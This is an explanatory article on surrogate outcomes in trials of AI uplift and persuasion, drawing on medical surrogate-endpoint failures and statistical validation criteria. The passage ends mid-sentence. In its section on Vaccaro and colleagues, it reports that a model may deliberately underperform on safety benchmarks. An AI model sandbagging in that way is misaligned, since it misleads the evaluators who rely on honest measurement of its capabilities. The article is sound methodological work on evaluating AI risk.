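# Surrogate outcomes in trials of AI uplift and AI persuasion

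## Why these trials measure a surrogate instead of the harm

A surrogate outcome is a result that researchers measure in place of the one they care about, usually because that one is too slow, too rare or too dangerous to observe. Trials of whether artificial intelligence (AI) helps people do harm rely almost entirely on surrogates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial. In the summer of 2025, the investigators gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working biology laboratory, about half of them with AI chatbots. The worry behind the trial was that AI might teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus, but the investigators counted how many participants completed a set of harmless tasks that resemble parts of that work.

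### Uplift, targets and surrogates

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, compared with a control group without it. In most of these trials, people in both groups may search the web, but only those in the AI arm may also use AI; the control group is called the internet arm. Researchers often report the comparison as a risk ratio, which is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the internet arm. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. In the virus trial, 4 of 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%) finished the central sequence of tasks, which gives a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

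Others use the word "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects usages that contradict one another. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserved it for studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no human participants.

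The target outcome is the real harm a trial should tell us about, such as a completed attack, a death or a harmful act. The surrogate outcome is what investigators measure in its place. Both ideas come from medicine, where a surrogate outcome is usually called a "surrogate endpoint". *A framework for the definition and interpretation of the use of surrogate endpoints* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2023) describes the target outcome in medicine as how a patient feels, functions or survives. Trials can measure blood pressure or tumour response instead, because waiting for deaths would require more patients, time and money.

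The line between surrogate and target outcomes is less clear than these definitions suggest. Ciani and colleagues asked 28 people at a consensus meeting to classify six outcomes from published trials, and the group did not reach agreement on any of them. For example, 72% called abstinence from smoking a surrogate and 24% did not. In a later survey, patients leaned towards "surrogate" and clinicians towards "target". Some outcomes in AI trials are similarly ambiguous. Suicidal thoughts are a harm in themselves because the person suffers from them, but researchers also treat them as a sign of the risk of a suicide attempt.

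### What research ethics and the law rule out

A trial that measured the target outcome directly would have to let some participants carry out attacks or come to serious harm, and count how many did. Several sets of rules prevent this, and they prohibit different things.

The *Belmont Report* (1979), written by a US national commission, sets out the principles behind American research ethics. Its principle of beneficence forbids researchers to injure one person however much others might gain, which rules out any trial that uses completed attacks as data. The report also counts risks to society at large, so researchers must consider the possible victims of a newly trained attacker as well as the volunteers. Full disclosure can spoil a persuasion experiment, and the report allows researchers to hide part of a study's purpose from subjects only if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal.

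The Common Rule turns such principles into regulation for research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an institutional review board may approve a study only if the study minimises risks to subjects and those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. The board may also suspend a study after unexpected serious harm to subjects. A self-harm trial with deaths as its outcome would therefore risk losing its approval when those deaths occurred.

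Under the Common Rule, review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research. A board can therefore check that volunteers are safe in the laboratory without asking how a volunteer or a reader of the published paper might later use the skill. Hong and colleagues obtained a review board's approval, then consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

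The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* requires that the importance of a medical study's objective outweigh the risks and burdens to participants, and that participants who are harmed receive treatment and compensation. Duties like these interfere with measurement in a study of self-harm, because an investigator who learns that a participant is in danger has to step in, which changes the outcome being measured.

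Research ethics mostly concerns what happens to people, but trials are also subject to weapons law, which restricts what people make. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars its member states from developing, producing or acquiring biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, and from making weapons to deliver them. Members must enforce the ban at home, and the UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 make violations a crime for individuals. The convention allows protective research, but a trial that ended in a working weapon would be very hard to justify on those grounds, whatever the investigators' motives and however willing the volunteers.

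The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 punish access without authorisation, so the owner's consent can turn a crime into a lawful security test. Cyber researchers can therefore use real attack techniques on real machines that they own or have permission to attack, though not on unwilling victims. No one's consent can make a biological weapon lawful, so cyber trials can, at least in principle, get closer to their target outcome than biological trials can.

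### Too rare to count

Suppose that none of these rules existed. Counting the harm would still fail, for arithmetical reasons. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each arm. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's "power") at the usual 5% significance level, it is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate of the event in the control arm and p₂ the rate in the AI arm. If the event is rare and AI doubles it, the formula shrinks to one line:

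**n ≈ 23.5 ÷ p₁, so a harm that one person in a million commits needs about 23.5 million people per arm.**

Even if an AI system multiplied the risk by five, a trial would need nearly three million people per arm to detect the increase. Trials of more common harms would also have to be very large. For a cause of death that kills one person in 10,000 over a year, roughly the order of the suicide rate in many countries, detecting a doubling would take about 235,000 people per arm, followed for a year. Detecting a 20% rise, which would be a public health disaster, would take more than four million per arm.

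The same formula shows why tasks that ordinary people sometimes complete are appealing. With 76 people per arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate only if about a fifth of the control group succeed. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the control group to succeed, but only 6.6% did, so even their surrogate was too rare for a trial of that size.

Recruiting people at higher risk would raise p₁ and allow a smaller trial. At a rate of one in a hundred, about 2,300 people per arm would be enough. For self-harm, this means enrolling people whom the investigators must protect, and protecting them well lowers the rate again. For attacks, there is no list of would-be attackers to recruit from.

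### Hidden, and hard to attribute

If researchers instead waited for harm to happen in the world and counted it, they would miss many of the events. A failed attempt to grow a pathogen may go unreported, a competent intruder can remain in a network undetected, and a company that finds the intruder may prefer not to disclose the breach. Propaganda that works looks like ordinary opinion. Even when the harm is public, the only record of AI's role may be a private chat log.

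Even when the chat log is available, it is hard to establish whether the chatbot caused the harm. If a person dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the log shows what the chatbot wrote but not what that person would have done without it. Random assignment solves this problem in a trial because the control arm shows what happens on average without AI, but only for outcomes common enough to appear in the data. A surge in national figures after the release of a new model would be suggestive, but other changes that year could also explain it.

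### Three substitutions

Investigators cannot measure the harm itself, so they measure a substitute. Most trials replace three things at once: the task, the point where measurement stops, and the people.

Participants work on a harmless substitute task that the investigators think needs the same skills as the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues chose five laboratory tasks, including growing cells and producing a harmless virus. A good substitute task shares its difficulties with the dangerous task. Experts judge whether it does, and they can be wrong about which difficulties matter.

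Measurement also stops early. The virus trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately without joining them into one project. Where the early step is one that every successful attacker must pass, simple probability shows what an early stop leaves out:

risk ratio for the harm = risk ratio for the early step × (A ÷ B)

Here A is the share of people who pass the early step in the AI arm who would go on to complete the harm, and B is the same share in the control arm. A trial measures the risk ratio for the early step, but not A or B. Suppose AI doubles the number of people who pass, but many of them pass by following instructions they don't understand, so A is half of B. The two effects cancel, and the risk ratio for the harm is 1. If AI also helps at every later step, A exceeds B and the early result understates the danger.

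Finally, the trials use volunteers in place of people who intend harm. In the virus trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates. The participants came from the Boston area, earned an hourly wage and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. Someone planning an attack may have stronger motives and far more time, but may also be less educated, afraid of arrest and working in a garage. It is unclear which way using volunteers biases the result.

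Persuasion trials make the same kinds of replacements. They may test an argument about tax policy, for example, instead of a call to violence. They typically measure a survey answer soon after the conversation rather than a much later vote or act. The investigators take the manipulator's place, and volunteers who know they are in a study replace an audience that does not know anyone is trying to influence it.

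In self-harm research, the person who may get hurt is the user of the AI system, and no one need intend to harm anyone else. Studies often use scripted messages or invented users instead of real conversations with people in crisis, and questionnaires about mood or suicidal thoughts instead of counts of attempts or deaths. Investigators who recruit real people have good reason to screen out those in most danger, so they study more stable people instead.

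Fixing one of these substitutions does not fix the others. A persuasion trial that records donations of real money measures behaviour instead of opinion, but the money still goes to a harmless cause and the donors are still volunteers. The table lists the common surrogates, the harm each stands for, and some of the differences between the two.

| Field | Surrogate outcome | Harm it stands for | What lies between them |
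|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry | Quality of a written attack plan | A completed attack | Materials, practical skill, detection |
| Biology, chemistry | Accuracy of a written protocol | Production of a dangerous agent | Work with the hands |
| Biology | Laboratory steps completed with harmless material | Production of a dangerous agent | Dangerous material, the whole workflow |
| Cyber | Intrusion into a simulated network | Intrusion into a real organisation | Live defenders, unfamiliar systems, legal risk |
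| Persuasion | Attitudes in a survey | Harmful votes, violence or other acts | Fading over time, rival messages, the step to action |
| Persuasion | Donations | Costly acts that serve a manipulator | A harmless cause, modest stakes |
| Self-harm | Suicidal thoughts | An attempt or a death | Most people with such thoughts make no attempt |

Written surrogates have an additional problem when the treatment is AI. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against narrow proxies that are easy to score, and notes that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length. Language models write very good prose, so a grader who reads two attack plans may score the AI-assisted one higher because it is better written.

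### The case for measuring what people can do

Many safety evaluations examine only what a model writes, without a trial with participants. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from MIT, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how much more harm people can do with a model than with conventional tools, which they call harmful capability uplift.

Their argument begins with the weaknesses of three established methods. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, test the model in isolation. A model may deliberately underperform on them, and scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general ability, so a developer can misrepresent ordinary capability gains as safety gains. Human raters only judge the model's output. Google, for instance, asked experts whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical,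 biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but this didn't test what anyone could do with the answers. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, ends once that output appears and rarely includes a comparison with what the same person could have done with a search engine.

The complaint about the missing comparison is hard to dispute, because the companies have in effect conceded it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats. Nobody can tell from a model's output alone whether it gave such assistance.

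Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to have at least three conditions: people with the usual tools but no AI, AI on its own, and people with AI. The AI-only condition is meant to reveal when participants merely pass on the model's output. Their main measure is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people alone, U = HAI ÷ H. When performance is a success rate, U is the risk ratio. They also apply U to quality scores and regard it as comparable across very different tasks. This is harder to accept, because doubling the success rate means twice as many people can do the task, while doubling a grader's score means a better document, and how much closer its writer has come to an attack depends on how the scale was designed.

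If nobody in the control group succeeds, H is zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. That is sensible for tasks that are impossible without AI, but in a small trial an infinite U can also arise by chance. If each arm has 76 people and the true success rate is 2% in both, so that AI has no effect, about one trial in six will still show no successes in the control arm and at least one in the AI arm.

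They consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, which reverses the usual priority in behavioural science. They therefore recommend trials with 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold uplift. They also ask investigators who find no significant difference to test whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand, since the absence of a significant result does not demonstrate safety. *Principles and Guidelines* instead guards more strictly against false alarms, with a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims rather than the usual 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of test runs with volunteers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. It recommends a rich description of how AI changes what participants do, arguing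 that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description is probably the better way to learn how uplift comes about, but a company that has promised to act once its model "significantly helps" a weapon-maker, as Anthropic has, needs some estimate of how large the help is.

The existing evidence falls well short of all these standards. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, none on persuasion or self-harm. Four have no reported sample size, and only one has public data. The reported values of U range from 0.94 to 2.5. All nine evaluations use a score or a completed exercise as the endpoint.

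Vaccaro and colleagues recognise that their own measure depends on substitute tasks, and they propose a way to check them. Researchers would score each task on the thinking, knowledge, resources and risks it involves, using 18 numbers in the paper's example, and use the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. They would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation in the other task, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which amounts to about 6%. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the substitute is valid. They state that they assumed the parameters for illustration, and these would be unsuitable for real use because they would give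 even a substitute with no similarity a 68% chance of being valid.

The harder problem is that checking a surrogate requires measuring uplift on the target task, which nobody is allowed to do when that task is dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first showing that uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks, then extending this to less similar ones. The step from the safe tasks to the dangerous one would still be an extrapolation. Even the "target task" in their worked example, a written plan for acquiring materials, is a surrogate for an attack.

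## The medical record of surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have often been able to test whether a surrogate predicts the real outcome, which can't be done for dangerous AI tasks. Doctors adopt a treatment because it improves a surrogate, and a later trial counts deaths, heart attacks or fractures. In several of those trials, the treatment improved the surrogate, but more patients died or broke bones than in the control group.

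### Four treatments that improved the surrogate

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. By the late 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two drugs that suppress these beats, encainide and flecainide, for patients with dangerous or troublesome rhythms. Doctors also prescribed them for milder disturbances. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

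The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so every patient later given a drug had already responded on the surrogate. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The risk ratio was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gave the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

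The final analysis also showed why doctors had not noticed the danger in ordinary practice. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were equally common in both groups. The drugs' only visible effect was on deaths, and when a patient died a few months after a heart attack, a doctor could easily attribute the death to the heart attack rather than the drug.

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which had not shown a significant excess of deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it, and this trial also ended early. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, criticizes doctors for extending CAST's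 result to heart conditions that the trial never studied.

The drug torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol. People with more HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007), 15,067 patients received a statin, and half of them also received torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 24.9%. But major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent in that group, and deaths were 58% more frequent (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but ended the trial early, after a median of 550 days according to NEJM Journal Watch.

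The drug had also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which at first seemed to explain the harm. However, the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most had lower mortality than those with a smaller rise. Another possible cause was the drug's effect on aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt, which it increased. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that the drug's intended action was itself harmful.

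In type 2 diabetes the usual surrogate is glycated haemoglobin, a blood measurement that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Patients with higher values have more heart disease. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* describes the design of the ACCORD trial, which randomly assigned 10,251 patients to an intensive target below 6% or a standard target between 7.0% and 7.9%. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that the intensive group reached 6.4%. That group had 257 deaths against 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio (the ratio of death rates over time) of 1.22. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

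This evidence of harm is weaker than CAST's, since the confidence interval for deaths starts at 1.01. The cause is also unclear. NEJM Journal Watch reports that dangerously low blood sugar, the natural explanation, accounted for few of the deaths. The excess occurred among intensively treated patients whose blood sugar stayed relatively high. *Protective effect* finds a benefit from intensive treatment after adjusting for patients who switched treatments, but this finding relies on modelling assumptions that the original randomised comparison does not need.

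How good a surrogate is depends on the target outcome. Blood sugar is a better surrogate for microvascular complications (damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys) than for cardiovascular outcomes. Two further trials of intensive control found no cardiovascular benefit either, but *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes* cites trials in which lower glycated haemoglobin reduced microvascular complications.

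Fluoride builds bone, and women with denser bones have fewer fractures. In a four-year trial, investigators gave 202 women with osteoporosis 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo, and gave all of them calcium. In the fluoride group, bone density rose by 35% in the lower spine but fell by 4% in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone. The fluoride group had 163 new fractures of the vertebrae and the placebo group had 136, not a significant difference, but the fluoride group had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

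*Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Kanis, Mallette and colleagues) contains the objection that the trial's design may have magnified the risks and hidden some of the benefits. Pooled evidence partly supports this. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, combined 11 trials with 1,429 participants and found the harm mainly at high doses and with tablets that release fluoride quickly. They found no significant reduction in vertebral fractures after four years, despite a 16.1% gain in spinal bone density, and the risk ratio for other fractures was 1.85.

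### How a surrogate fails

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets published the standard account of these failures. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints a diagram from it. They argue that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome. A surrogate can correlate with the outcome and still fail this requirement, in several ways.

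A surrogate may predict an outcome without affecting it. HDL may be high because a person is healthy, in which case raising it with a drug would not protect the arteries. Dalcetrapib, a drug related to torcetrapib, raised HDL by roughly a third in a trial of 15,871 patients but had no effect on heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease.

Alternatively, the surrogate may lie on only one of several paths to the outcome. Diabetes is associated with heart disease through blood pressure, cholesterol and clotting as well as blood sugar, so a treatment that lowers only blood sugar leaves most of the risk. This would explain why ACCORD's intensive treatment did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events, but not why more patients died.

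A treatment can also do harm in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone is a likely example, because a cholesterol test doesn't detect it. Fluoride is a clearer example, because a scan of the spine shows the bone gained there but not the bone lost in the forearm.

Fleming and DeMets also describe the opposite error, in which the treatment works by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Maloney points out that beta blockers improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A company that screened drugs only by how well they suppressed extra beats might have kept encainide and rejected the beta blocker. The equivalent in an AI trial would be a null result for a model that helps attackers with something the substitute task leaves out.

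These explanations all assume that investigators measured the surrogate properly, but *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* raises the possibility that they did not. In one trial, the breast cancer drug everolimus lengthened progression-free survival (the time before a tumour grows or the patient dies) by 6.5 months, but patients did not live longer. If the frailest patients in the treatment arm leave a trial early because of side effects, the investigators stop counting them, and the remaining patients make the drug look better than it is.

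The scheme is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. In 1988, cardiologists had a plausible theory that extra heartbeats triggered fatal rhythms and that suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths. Even after CAST, its investigators could not tell whether the extra beats had only been a sign of heart damage or the drugs had themselves caused fatal rhythms.

### Two surrogates that held up

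High blood pressure also correlates with later illness, and in this case lowering the surrogate does prevent illness. In the Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program, 4,736 people aged 60 or over with high systolic pressure received either a diuretic, with a second drug if they needed it, or placebos. After five years, average systolic pressure was about 12 mm Hg lower in the treated group, and 5.2% of that group had had a stroke, compared with 8.2% of the placebo group.

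Drugs that lower blood pressure in quite different ways produce the same result, which suggests that the benefit in this trial did not come from some other effect of the diuretic. Ettehad and colleagues (2016) pooled 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants and found that each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure cut strokes by 27% and deaths from all causes by 13%. Doxazosin is one exception. In a large American trial, it lowered blood pressure nearly as well as a diuretic, but about twice as many patients taking it developed heart failure, and the investigators stopped giving it.

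In HIV, the link between surrogate and disease is even closer. The surrogate is viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in a millilitre of blood. In a study of about 1,600 untreated men in the 1990s, AIDS developed within six years in 5% of those with the lowest viral loads and 80% of those with the highest. This was only a correlation, of the kind that had misled cardiologists, but randomised trials soon tested it. In one trial, 1,156 patients with advanced infection received two drugs, and half of the patients also received indinavir, which blocks an enzyme the virus needs. Adding indinavir suppressed viral load much further, and 6% of the patients who received it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others.

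An earlier HIV surrogate, the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys), had done much worse. The Concorde trial compared immediate with delayed zidovudine treatment in 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of that group were alive, compared with 94% of the group whose treatment was delayed. CD4 counts predicted who would fall ill but did not show that the virus was becoming resistant to a drug taken alone. A viral load test shows resistance because the amount of virus in the blood rises again.

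Investigators have also studied what happens when viral load rises. In a trial of 5,472 patients reported in 2006, half stopped treatment whenever their CD4 count was high enough, which let the virus rebound. Their rate of death or serious infection was 2.6 times that of patients who stayed on treatment. By then the FDA had for some years accepted viral load suppression as grounds for full approval of new HIV drugs.

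Viral load and blood pressure both have a short causal route to the harm, since HIV causes AIDS and high blood pressure physically damages arteries. The benefits of lowering them were also large enough to outweigh most side effects, and drugs with different side effects gave similar results, so an unmeasured action of one drug is unlikely to explain the pattern. Extra heartbeats also had a plausible causal link to death, but no set of trials had shown that suppressing them saved lives. The formal criteria for validating a surrogate are mostly attempts to specify what such a set of trials must show.

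Bone density is a recent success. The FDA formally qualified it as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials on 19 December 2025, 35 years after the fluoride trial, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). The effort to qualify it began in 2013 and used existing trials, because the agency asks for evidence across several trials that effects on a surrogate predict effects on the outcome. Bone density misled researchers about fluoride but was informative about other drugs, so its qualification does not settle how far to trust it for a new kind of drug.

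### How often surrogates mislead

Famous failures are a biased sample, and reviewers keep citing the same few. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists CAST, fluoride, hormone therapy, a prostate cancer marker and the lowering of eye pressure in glaucoma. Eye pressure no longer belongs on that list, because a British trial published in 2015 found that pressure-lowering drops slowed the loss of vision.

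In 2013 Oriana Ciani and colleagues compared 84 trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. The surrogate trials reported larger benefits, by a factor of 1.46 in the odds ratio (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). If the typical trial of a patient-relevant outcome found an odds ratio of 0.75, the typical surrogate trial would have found about 0.51.

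*Surrogate endpoints in trials* presents this figure as proof that surrogate trials overestimate health benefits by more than 40%, but the comparison doesn't support so strong a claim, because the two sets of trials tested different treatments in different patients. Part of the gap may also be real, since a drug can have a large effect on the surrogate and a smaller one on the outcome. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, explain that outcomes such as survival often reflect many factors, which dilutes the effect of any one treatment. Either way, a reader who assumes that a treatment helps patients as much as it improves the surrogate will usually overestimate the benefit.

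Many surrogates in use have never been properly validated. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the marker to effects on patients. Of the 15 that had one, only 3 showed consistently strong associations.

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has allowed it to approve drugs for serious diseases on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, provided that the company then runs a confirmatory trial. FDA staff counted 93 such approvals for cancer up to 2017 and reported that 55% had met this requirement, 5% had been withdrawn and the rest were still waiting. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019) found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of the 93 approvals. For another 19 the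 trials had used the same surrogate as the original trial, and for 20 they had used a different one. Much of the confirmatory evidence therefore still relied on surrogates.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) later examined 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, but 43% had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. Official conversion is therefore a poor test of whether the surrogate was right. The drugs without a demonstrated benefit were not necessarily useless, since some trials were unfinished and others had not measured survival well.

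The best-known dispute over a surrogate endpoint concerns aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid protein from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, halted two large trials in 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. Once the remaining data were included, the high dose had removed amyloid in both trials but slowed cognitive decline in only one, by 22%. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers recommended approval. The agency approved the drug in 2021 anyway, because it judged that reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow decline, and three of the advisers resigned.

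The Institute for Progress, which favours wider use of good surrogates, calls this case "unusually egregious". The drug cost $56,000 a year, Medicare restricted coverage, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024 before finishing the confirmatory trial. Ciani and colleagues note that the FDA also used amyloid to grant accelerated approval to a second antibody, lecanemab. Before that approval in January 2023, a trial of 1,795 patients had found that lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. The two drugs cleared the same protein but had different records on the outcome patients care about, and how much a half-point difference matters to patients is still disputed.

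### The case for using surrogates anyway

Waiting for the target outcome also leads to deaths. Congress and the FDA developed accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic, when patients could expect to die before a conventional trial finished. Because trials with surrogates are smaller and shorter, the same money can pay for tests of more treatments, and companies can abandon a failed drug sooner.

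Surrogate endpoints also change which diseases attract research. According to a 2015 study described by the Institute for Progress, the FDA relied on surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research spending by 7% to 23%. If companies had to prove that every drug for a slow-moving disease prolonged life, they would develop fewer such drugs.

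Defenders of surrogate endpoints accept that some will be wrong and rely on later trials to correct them. This has sometimes worked. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, then revoked that use when further trials showed no gain in survival. Progression-free survival had predicted survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but predicted it poorly in breast cancer, and only the later trials could have shown that. In 2022 Congress strengthened this check by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

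However, correction can be slow. The FDA approved rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Pooled trials and a study of 4,447 patients took about ten years to establish that the drug increased admissions for heart failure without reducing overall cardiovascular risk. The Institute for Progress concedes that cancer drugs usually stay on sale, and insurers keep paying for them, even after confirmatory trials fail to show longer survival. The defenders' argument therefore depends on someone running the trial and a regulator acting on the result.

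### The trial that AI researchers cannot run

CAST was feasible because deaths were common among its patients. With death rates of 3.0% and 7.7%, a trial needs about 370 people per arm for 80% power, and CAST had roughly twice that. A trial that counted rare attacks would need millions. CAST was also ethical, even though its outcome was death, because its investigators expected the drugs to save lives and stopped giving them once the data suggested that they increased deaths. A trial that gave would-be attackers an AI system and counted their victims could not be justified in that way.

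Medicine also has a few target outcomes that researchers cannot ethically test in people. They cannot expose volunteers to anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, so the FDA may approve such products on the basis of animal experiments. Researchers vaccinate animals, expose them to the disease and record which antibody levels go with survival, then check whether the vaccine produces comparable levels in people. This requires extrapolating from animals to humans, but the researchers have at least observed the target outcome in animals. Trials of AI uplift for biological attacks have no animal model, and their substitute tasks stop before any attack.

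## The statistical tests a surrogate must pass

In each of the medical failures, patients with better surrogate values tended to do better, and the treatment improved the surrogate. Statisticians have since tried to specify what else must be true before a result on a surrogate supports a conclusion about the target outcome.

Suppose investigators ask would-be attackers to write a plan, and graders mark each plan good or poor. Without AI, 20% write a good plan. Attackers succeed 10% of the time with a good plan and 1% of the time with a poor one, so 2.8% succeed overall (0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1%). With AI, 60% write a good plan. The trial stops there. The effect on successful attacks then depends on success rates that the trial doesn't measure:

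| Situation | Good plans | Success with a good plan | Success with a poor plan | Attackers who succeed | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% | |
| AI, success rates unchanged | 60% | 10% | 1% | 6.4% | 2.3 |
| AI, good plans hide poor understanding | 60% | 3% | 1% | 2.2% | 0.8 |
| AI also helps with execution | 60% | 20% | 3% | 13.2% | 4.7 |

AI triples the number of good plans in all three AI rows, so the surrogate result is the same in each. A null result on plans would be just as ambiguous. If AI left the share of good plans at 20% but helped with execution as in the last row, 6.4% of attackers would succeed, the same share as when AI triples the number of good plans and does nothing else.

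### Why correlation is not enough

An obvious check is the individual-level association, which is whether people with good plans succeed more often than people with poor ones. They do in every row of the table. Even when good plans hide poor understanding, an analyst who pooled two equal arms would find that 4.75% of people with good plans succeed, compared with 1% of the others. The surrogate would look excellent even though AI had reduced the number of successful attacks.

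In *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014) blame the early failures of surrogates in medicine mainly on the belief that an outcome is a valid surrogate if it is associated with the true outcome.

Even an almost perfect correlation can go with treatment effects in opposite directions. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, construct a case in which half the people receive a treatment (A = 1) and, independently, half have some background trait (X = 1):

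S = A + αX + noise

Y = −A + αX + noise

The treatment raises the surrogate S by one unit and lowers the outcome Y by one unit, while a trait of strength α raises both. The correlation between S and Y is 0.25(α² − 1) ÷ (1.25 + 0.25α²), which is 0.94 when α = 10 and approaches 1 as α grows. In an uplift trial, the trait could be general ability, which helps people both write plans and carry them out, with or without AI.

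### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard definition. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reserves the word "surrogate" for an outcome on which a test for any treatment effect is also a valid test for an effect on the target. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the target outcome, his central condition is

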